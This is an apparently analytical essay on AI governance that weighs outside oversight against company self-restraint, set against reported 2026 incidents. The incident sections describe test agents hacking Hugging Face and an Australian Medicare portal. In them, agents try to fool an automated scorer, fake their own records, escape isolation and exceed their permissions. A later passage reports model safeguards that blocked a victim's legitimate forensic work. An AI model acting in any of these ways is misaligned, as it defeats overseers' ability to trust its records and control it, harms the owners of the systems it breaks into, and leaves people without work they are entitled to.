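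OpenAI published a fairly candid account of its failings on 26 August. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so they repaired the damage they could see and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

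OpenAI also had programs that monitor what its models write while they reason, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The company has since paused some of its training and now requires this monitoring for all tests in which its most capable models use software tools.

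Nobody had more expertise or information about these agents than OpenAI, yet Hugging Face noticed the attack first. This is strong evidence that outsiders have something to contribute. It is weaker evidence for government oversight, because Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security engineers and was watching its own systems, not OpenAI's.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents thought and did, and a copy of the message board.

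The agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators' most useful addition to OpenAI's own account concerned the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasised that agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of meeting on the message board. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

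A company that thinks its agents want the answers will try to prevent a repetition by hiding the answers better, but this does nothing about agents that want to deceive whoever marks the test. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had successfully faked. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but an inspector who relies on such records has reason to worry.

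Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the limits of their work. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement restricted them to seven questions. They could not question the main model or assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

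The Decoder reports that a full investigation, as METR had earlier described it, would ask whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation produced much less, but it did produce findings that OpenAI's engineers, with more time and better access, had not made central to their own account.

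Officials have also had some influence. In an interview, Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before it released new models in July (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what the changes were, so the public cannot tell whether officials spotted something important or asked for things that made no difference.

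### Boeing's inspectors

A regulator that lacks expertise can use experts from the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei proposes as a model for regulating AI, authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to check their employer's work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than FAA officials could, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

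After the two 737 MAX crashes, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined how this worked at Boeing. Its final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new flight control software activated by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

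A 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, which the committee also obtained, found that 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. In other cases, FAA specialists with the relevant expertise raised objections, but they lacked the authority to act on them, and managers at the agency overruled them in Boeing's favour.

Self-inspection is probably riskier for AI than for aircraft. Aircraft engineers check designs against detailed standards built up over decades. AI has few such standards, so a company that inspected itself would also decide what counts as passing. Some of OpenAI's agents also altered their own test records, a problem aircraft inspectors don't face.

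AI also differs from aviation in ways that make its accidents harder to notice and correct. The public learns of an airliner crash within hours, and regulators around the world were able to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash. But a break-in by an AI agent may go unnoticed for months, and nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Doing little until the first visible accident may be tolerable in aviation, after many years of learning from crashes, but it would be a poor plan for AI, because the first accident that everybody sees might also be the worst.

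### The Medicare portal

The Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites in June. The agent was researching public medical spending and got into non-public files on a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Neither he nor OpenAI reported any evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

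The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws largely on the Guardian's reporting, give the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier training and tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
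| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI's notice, a five-paragraph email, came 84 days after the access. OpenAI didn't know about the access for roughly two months, then took nearly four weeks to write the email. The government was also slow. It took 12 days to ask OpenAI a question, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed further delays in Canberra. Albanese wanted his investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

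A narrow investigation can also miss related incidents. The agent got into the portal eight days before the start of the period that OpenAI had opened to Wijk and colleagues, who also had no mandate to look for similar incidents. OpenAI had known about the Australian break-in for more than a week when it published its report on Hugging Face on 26 August, but Australia had to wait another 15 days to be told.

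Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him explaining that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary notices. Kwon said it would now notify people before it fully understood an incident, and that it had recently told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. He supported compulsory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

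### What a reporting duty would miss

A compulsory system would have helped Australia somewhat, but reporting deadlines usually run from the moment a company learns of an incident. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of learning of the incident in mid-August, as New York will require for critical incidents, Australia would have been told roughly three weeks earlier. Only a duty to monitor agents and review the records promptly could have shortened the two months before OpenAI learned of it.

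The break-in might not have been reportable anyway under California's definition or the EU's binding one, because it injured nobody and did no physical damage. Laws that define an incident by the damage it causes will miss cases in which an agent behaved very dangerously but happened to do little damage.

They also leave out near misses. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents that should have been isolated talking to one another and going online. Nobody had yet reported that the agents had broken into another organisation, so there was no victim to warn. A warning then would still have been far more useful than a full report in August. Aviation handles near misses through a confidential programme, run by NASA, where pilots and others can report mistakes that did not end in an accident.

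Reports may also fail to reach the people who need them. California's and New York's laws require developers to inform those states, but a report filed in New York doesn't help an Australian health agency unless someone passes it on. Foreign governments and small companies without security teams depend on the developer to find and contact the right person.

More reports are useful only if somebody can deal with them. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar break-ins and found none in Australia. If developers had to report every odd action in such a collection, officials would soon stop reading the reports. Services Australia checked the relevant inbox once a day, and the message still took four more days to reach the specialists. If developers have a duty to report, the government also needs a duty to have someone competent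 handle the reports.

### Inspectors and secrets

People who object that inspection spreads dangerous information are often thinking of theft. The most persuasive version of this objection draws on Aschenbrenner's fear that China would steal American models, though he did not oppose inspection himself. A stolen model could help a rival catch up or let a terrorist remove its safeguards, and each additional person with access is someone else a spy can bribe, threaten or hack.

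How much inspectors add to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already have access. If 500 employees can reach a company's secrets and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39.4%. Adding ten equally trustworthy inspectors would raise it to 40.0%. These figures are invented, and inspectors might be more dangerous than employees because they visit several companies and could leak the secrets of all of them. But a company that already gives hundreds of employees access cannot plausibly treat ten more people as the main threat.

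The access inspectors need also varies a great deal. An official can learn that a break-in has happened without access to a model's weights, but an investigator may need the agents' complete records to find out why it happened. Wijk and colleagues saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

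The arrangement protected OpenAI's secrets well, but its weakness is that the company under investigation decided what to redact. A law could instead give that power to a judge or a security agency without making the secrets less safe.

Incident reports can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI's email to Services Australia outlined how the model had got in, and it went to a public inbox. If an attacker had read it before engineers fixed the flaw, they could have used it for a second break-in. That risk is a good reason to use secure channels and delay publication, but not to leave the victim uninformed.

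In July the greater danger to OpenAI's secrets came from inside the company. Its agents obtained administrator access and reached credentials for its cloud systems, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. An inspector might have made those secrets safer by asking in June why the monitors were not running on the hacking tests.

### Rules written too early

The last complaint is that nobody yet knows which rules would make AI safe. Amodei cites his own company's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. He says that when Anthropic wrote fixed requirements for future models, the ones that mattered very little were likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were left out. A company can rewrite its own policy in a few weeks, but legislators find it much harder to rewrite a law.

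He connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. His solution was to regulate in stages. In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that later laws could address dangers people had already seen. By June 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

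While investigating the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the intruder's commands, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the work. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead. AI companies, not a legislature, had written the rule that blocked this legitimate work, and they had every reason to get it right. The difficulty of targeting rules well is therefore no argument for leaving them all to developers.

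Altman is more concerned with what rules might prevent people from doing. In May 2025 a senator asked him whether self-regulation was enough. He answered, "No, I think some policy is good," but said he had grown more afraid that it could go too far, according to Tech Brew (2025). In September 2026 he said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after he first testified in 2023. He attributed its failure to do so partly to the difficulty of knowing "how to regulate the right things", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

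He made his fullest case for a "lighter-touch" approach soon afterwards, in an interview with Politico. He said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for "people having the agency". The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him as saying that he would not trade those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. He argued that society would become more resilient as it learned to cope.

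This is a reasonable view of many technologies. Cars, for example, are legal even though some people use them to rob banks. Altman also fears the alternative. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* reports his worry that people afraid of losing control of AI could end up handing that control to a few companies or individuals.

But Altman would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* adds that he supports tougher rules in some areas, agreed with Amodei's call to slow the most advanced systems, and objects most to rules that would restrict what people can do with AI. Kanchwala's *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits* quotes him as saying there was still "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation. Altman bases his case for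 lighter regulation on the benefits of AI, so it doesn't support the claim that developers need more freedom to prevent a catastrophe.

The L.A. Times column asks why people like Altman should decide how much harm the benefits are worth. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had agreed to accept harm in exchange for those benefits. Both break-ins came from models that the public could not use, so requiring OpenAI to monitor its internal tests would not have reduced the agency of anyone outside the company.

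Altman's exception is also hard to apply. He would tolerate major hacks but not a serious loss of control, and the attack on Hugging Face was a major hack by agents that OpenAI had lost control of for some days. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". If the developer decides which incidents are serious, it also decides when lighter oversight should end.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questions whether governments need to predict much. The L.A. Times column quotes her argument that long-standing laws, including those on product liability, already apply to AI companies. Such laws do not go out of date quickly, because a court can judge whether a company was careless without having predicted exactly how it would be. However, they mostly operate after someone has been harmed, and would be useless after human extinction.

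New laws can also avoid much of the problem if they leave the technical details to people who can change them. If a law had prescribed a particular test for dangerous models in 2024, that test would probably be outdated by now. But a requirement that companies monitor their agents, tell the owners of any system the agents broke into, and let an investigator see the records would have been just as useful in July 2026 as on the day it passed.

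## Self-restraint: what companies promised and what they did

A developer free of outside control would have to stop itself when its work became too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both expected this to be hard because the people who build a model have a financial and reputational stake in it, so each company gave some people inside it the power to overrule others. Events since 2023 have tested several of these arrangements, and in 2026 both companies slowed their work though no law required it.

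### Boards, trusts and safety policies

The directors of OpenAI's original non-profit controlled its for-profit company. They owed their duty to the mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

A public benefit corporation is much closer to an ordinary company. It has shareholders and can make unlimited profit, but Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic has been one since its founding, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. This form protects directors from shareholder lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit. It does much less to restrain directors who put profit first, since they can usually say they weighed safety too.

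Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, and their share of the board was designed to grow into a majority. The trustees do not approve models or training runs, but they can replace directors, who have the power to replace Amodei.

Safety policies tie what a company may do with a model to the results of tests. Anthropic based the "AI Safety Levels" in its Responsible Scaling Policy on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that a level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. For a level 3 model, Anthropic had to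 improve protection against theft and block dangerous answers. If it could not do this at once, it had to find a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original non-profit board | The directors, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities | The directors, within charity law |
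| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | The directors and a majority of the voting shares |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Anthropic described it in 2023 | Anthropic, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders | The trustees with the board or the other shareholders, or a very large majority of shareholders without the trustees |
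| Safety policy | The company, and in some states the attorney general if the company breaks the framework it published | The company's board |

People whom an AI model might kill cannot enforce any of these unless they own shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made it easier for shareholders to sue, because they now need only $2 million in shares rather than 2% of the company, which would cost $26 billion at a market value of $1.3 trillion. Many investors can afford $2 million, but most shareholders worry more about losing money than about biological weapons.

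State attorneys general also have less power over safety policies than they appear to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore limit the document a court might enforce to modest promises and put more ambitious ones in a policy it can rewrite.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

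OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023. They said he had been "not consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, quickly offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept.

Many of those employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because OpenAI had been planning to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

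The directors had the legal right to do what they did, and no investor could outvote them. But OpenAI was worth very little without its staff, and the board could not make them stay. Any future board that wants to stop a profitable project will face the same difficulty, particularly if it can't explain its reasons in public.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which concluded in 2024 that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the directors relied on Altman for much of the information they needed to supervise him.

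### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would own shares in but no longer control. It said it needed to raise more money than investors would provide under the existing structure. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to challenge the plan in court. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

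OpenAI completed a revised version that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The change also removed the limit on investors' profits. In return for not opposing it, the attorneys general obtained several conditions, including that directors of the business must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits on safety and security, and that the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

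Those powers are stronger than the ones most companies give to anyone who worries about safety. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so if the Foundation overruled the business, most of its directors would be overruling their own decisions. The committee's power also covers only releases, so it would not have applied to the unreleased models behind the summer's break-ins.

The episode is poor evidence for relying on self-restraint. OpenAI tried to remove the main check on its own conduct once that check made it harder to raise money. Part of the check survived because two state officials could have gone to court, which is a form of external oversight.

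### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy had a fairly encouraging test in February 2025. Members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to launch their own models, and Amodei was completing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. But he told the team to take the time it needed, according to Infobae, citing Bloomberg. After almost a week of tests, the team decided the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

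Amodei called the decision painful, but it delayed the company by about a week, and the tests produced the result that everybody at Anthropic must have hoped for. It would have been harder for the company to show restraint if the model had failed the tests and the delay had lasted many months.

When Anthropic introduced the policy in September 2023, it said the system of levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. This requirement applied regardless of Anthropic's lead over its rivals, although the policy allowed the company to loosen the requirements if someone else's recklessness was already endangering the world.

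Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the promise depend on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. If it does, the company will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", or until it has used up the lead. Without a significant lead, it no longer promises to stop.

Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest rival and needs five months to make a model safe. It would have paused for all five months under the old promise, but under the new one it could resume after two with the problem unsolved. Anthropic also decides how large its lead is, and it has to guess because rivals have unreleased models.

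Besides Kaplan's point that a company that stopped would lose credibility, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also thought a single company might be unable to meet some of the requirements for very capable models, such as security against a powerful state's hackers. OpenAI had already allowed itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

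These may be good reasons, but most of them already applied in 2023, when it was obvious that other companies might not stop. By 2026, Anthropic's models were much more capable, and keeping the promise was more likely to require a sacrifice. If a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it requires a sacrifice, the promise is useful mainly as a statement of what the company currently intends.

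Anthropic offered more openness in exchange, including regular reports on the risks of its models. Mowshowitz appreciates these reports and says that those from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain things that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both started pausing a few months after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

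According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. It had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. The company also paused some of its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

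Criteria of this kind are better than a fixed date because a team that hasn't fixed the problem has to keep working on it. But Anthropic wrote the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says both companies "largely restarted" training after strengthening their internal safeguards.

OpenAI paused again in late September, this time more broadly. It said it would suspend all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved software tools. OpenAI reported that the trigger was an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that additional safeguards were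 in place.

A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. KTVU, drawing on the Associated Press, reports that OpenAI researchers had raised the safety concerns. Employees had saved Altman's job in 2023, and here they seem to have helped stop a product, so their influence can work for restraint as well as against it.

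There are no published figures for how much money these decisions cost. OpenAI lost any extra revenue GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale less than a month earlier. The pauses in training probably hurt progress more than sales, and outsiders have no good way to estimate the lost progress.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best evidence for self-restraint came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company was not responding to a safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

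Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the time to move staff to safety projects and set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, to make their weights harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. Before using major new methods in training, it was checking whether they would make its models harder to align or monitor.

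Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half of Anthropic's lead. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he says that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", but he gives no total.

As a hypothetical example of what the delay might have cost, leaving a tenth of Anthropic's computing capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $460 million, based on its third-quarter computing spending of nearly $10 billion. But the company could instead have used the chips for other research or to serve customers, and the direct cost would then have been close to nothing.

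Anthropic's share price is no better guide to whether the announcement hurt the company. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion when Scripps News published its report, but investors were selling AI shares generally. Anthropic also made the announcement 11 days after its share sale, so the news could not have reduced the amount it raised.

Outsiders can't easily confirm exactly what Anthropic has stopped. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, though the same report notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months. Mathur and KTVU describe only a delay in training. Anyone can see that a company has not put a model on sale, but outsiders would need access to its computers to confirm that it isn't training one.

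La Nación and other outlets could only repeat Amodei's assurance that no incident caused the delay. He may well be telling the truth, and Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins itself. Google was less forthcoming. Its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, and according to KTVU, Google disclosed the attacks in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could in principle check both the delay and the reason for it, if the company gives them enough access.

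### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that makes self-restraint something like official policy. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

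The signatories describe four layers of controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates the White House and the companies agreed to on 3 December, more than two months later.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December |
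|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
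| Independent committee of the board | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes what they reveal | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The company chooses everyone who checks it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. An auditor who wants to keep a client therefore has some reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes one auditor's methods can look for another.

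An auditor's job under the Accord is also to check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so controls intended to do very little may pass. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the published undertakings do not require the company to show those reports to the government or the public.

The Accord creates no penalties for a company that breaks its word and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that lied to its investors about an audit might still be liable under other laws, but that would be true even if it had not signed the Accord.

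In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States compares the Accord with those agreements. By law, a company's commitments to that committee must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The signatories of the Accord wrote that they "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. No government lawyer would accept "believe" or "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The official finds a plain "will" only in the companies' promise to meet regularly to establish standards.

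This reading is slightly harsh. In the Western Journal's text, the signatories also declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. That promise is vague, but the dates agreed in December make it easier to notice if a company has done nothing. The signatories also accepted that turning the steps into law may later make sense.

Not much else has happened under the Accord so far. Days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the force's leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and that it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due around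 1 February 2027. The law firm also sees the Accord as a change of direction, because in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before their release.

The order of the deadlines is odd, because companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, and board committees may review compliance on the day those standards are due. A serious audit could hardly finish before the spring.

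### Who decided to stop, and to start again

In every pause of 2026, the company's own leaders decided when to stop, what to stop and when the problem was solved well enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards organisation, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

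The pauses are also a biased sample. Companies usually announce a pause, but they don't announce that a safety team asked for another month and didn't get it. So the record shows that executives sometimes give up time and perhaps money for safety, but not how often they refuse to.

The companies also haven't faced the hardest case. Of these delays, the longest whose length they have disclosed is about six weeks, and Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable. He believes AI can be built safely, and added in his November essay that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time if he is wrong, or why he would then stop. Amodei's statement includes no test that Anthropic could fail and doesn't name anyone who could tell the company it had failed.

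Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but thinks people should judge Anthropic by what it does. In a post that Common Dreams reproduces, he accuses the company of lobbying for as little democratic oversight as possible. To give Anthropic a way to prove him wrong, he proposes that somebody write the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and that the company say publicly whether it supports the bill.

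Amodei, who heads the company with the best recent record of restraint, does not claim that self-restraint is enough. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The strong form of the argument for latitude requires that trust.

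## Concentration of power: the critics' case and the replies

Critics oppose freeing AI companies from oversight for three reasons, and an answer to one may not answer the others. Some say the companies talk about catastrophe because it brings them money, staff and favorable laws. Others say nobody should hold power without being accountable for it, however sincere they are. Still others say unchecked power is itself one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

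A founder who proved that her fear of catastrophe was genuine would answer only the complaint about her motives, because sincere people have often governed badly. She should be most troubled by the objection that even a careful developer with unchecked power might cause a catastrophe, since critics can raise it while agreeing with her that preventing one is vital.

Power is concentrated when a few people can impose decisions on many who have no effective way to resist or remove them. This is different from size. A small committee that decides who gets the only treatment for a disease has a great deal of this power, much more than a huge company has over customers who can easily leave.

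### Whether the fear is self-serving

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Oman Observer, 2024) that some of the fascination with superintelligence is hype, which helps the industry attract talent and investment. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar charge in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It calls AGI "The Argument to End All Arguments", because companies can use a vague but supposedly inevitable future to justify what they already want to do.

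The companies certainly benefit from the idea that AGI is near, but that doesn't make the idea false. Some of the people most frightened of AGI have nothing to gain from the companies' success. Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to shut down all large training runs, which would ruin every frontier developer.

A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word, as when it claims that its rivals are reckless or that its unreleased model is safe. They then have good reason to ask what the company gains if they believe the claim. Motives matter less when a company argues that advanced AI will be hard to control, because anyone can examine that argument.

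### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this "Distraction Argument" from blog posts, press reports and a *Nature* editorial. Its premises are that talk of extinction has four effects and that, if it does, it distracts people from present harms.

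For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and call for self-regulation | Executives are powerful in many industries, where they usually play risks down, and many academics and politicians signed the same warning about extinction |
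| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | There is little evidence that they do this consistently, and frightening lawmakers would be a risky way to avoid regulation |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They concluded that the argument was "largely unsupported", though they accepted that some distraction was possible. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose between the two.

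Some of the critics' evidence is out of date. California has since passed SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risk. That shows politicians are now more willing to legislate about future AI, but it doesn't show that they neglected deepfakes to do so. Hao's account of Altman's first Senate appearance, in which he steered questions about jobs and copyright towards rogue AI, also fits the complaint well. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but this one involves the head of the industry's best-known company.

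One of the seven philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. He therefore also has an interest in the answer, but readers can check the reasoning. A few companies may still have too much power even if nobody has been distracted.

### Companies as empires

Hao's main charge is about power. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she sees each leading AI company as an empire. Empires, she said, used to justify themselves by pointing to worse ones, as when the British claimed to be better than the Dutch and the French claimed to be better than the British. Each said it had to grow strong to stop a wicked rival from ruling the world, and each believed it was bringing civilization to the people whose land and labour it took.

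She hears the same claim from AI companies, each of which presents itself as the only one with the scientific and moral clarity to save everybody. In her account, OpenAI started the race by casting itself as the good alternative to Google and DeepMind, then used far more data and computing power to stay ahead. The companies' claim relies on the third premise of the argument for latitude, that the world is safer if a careful developer builds AGI first, but she doesn't believe any of them is that developer.

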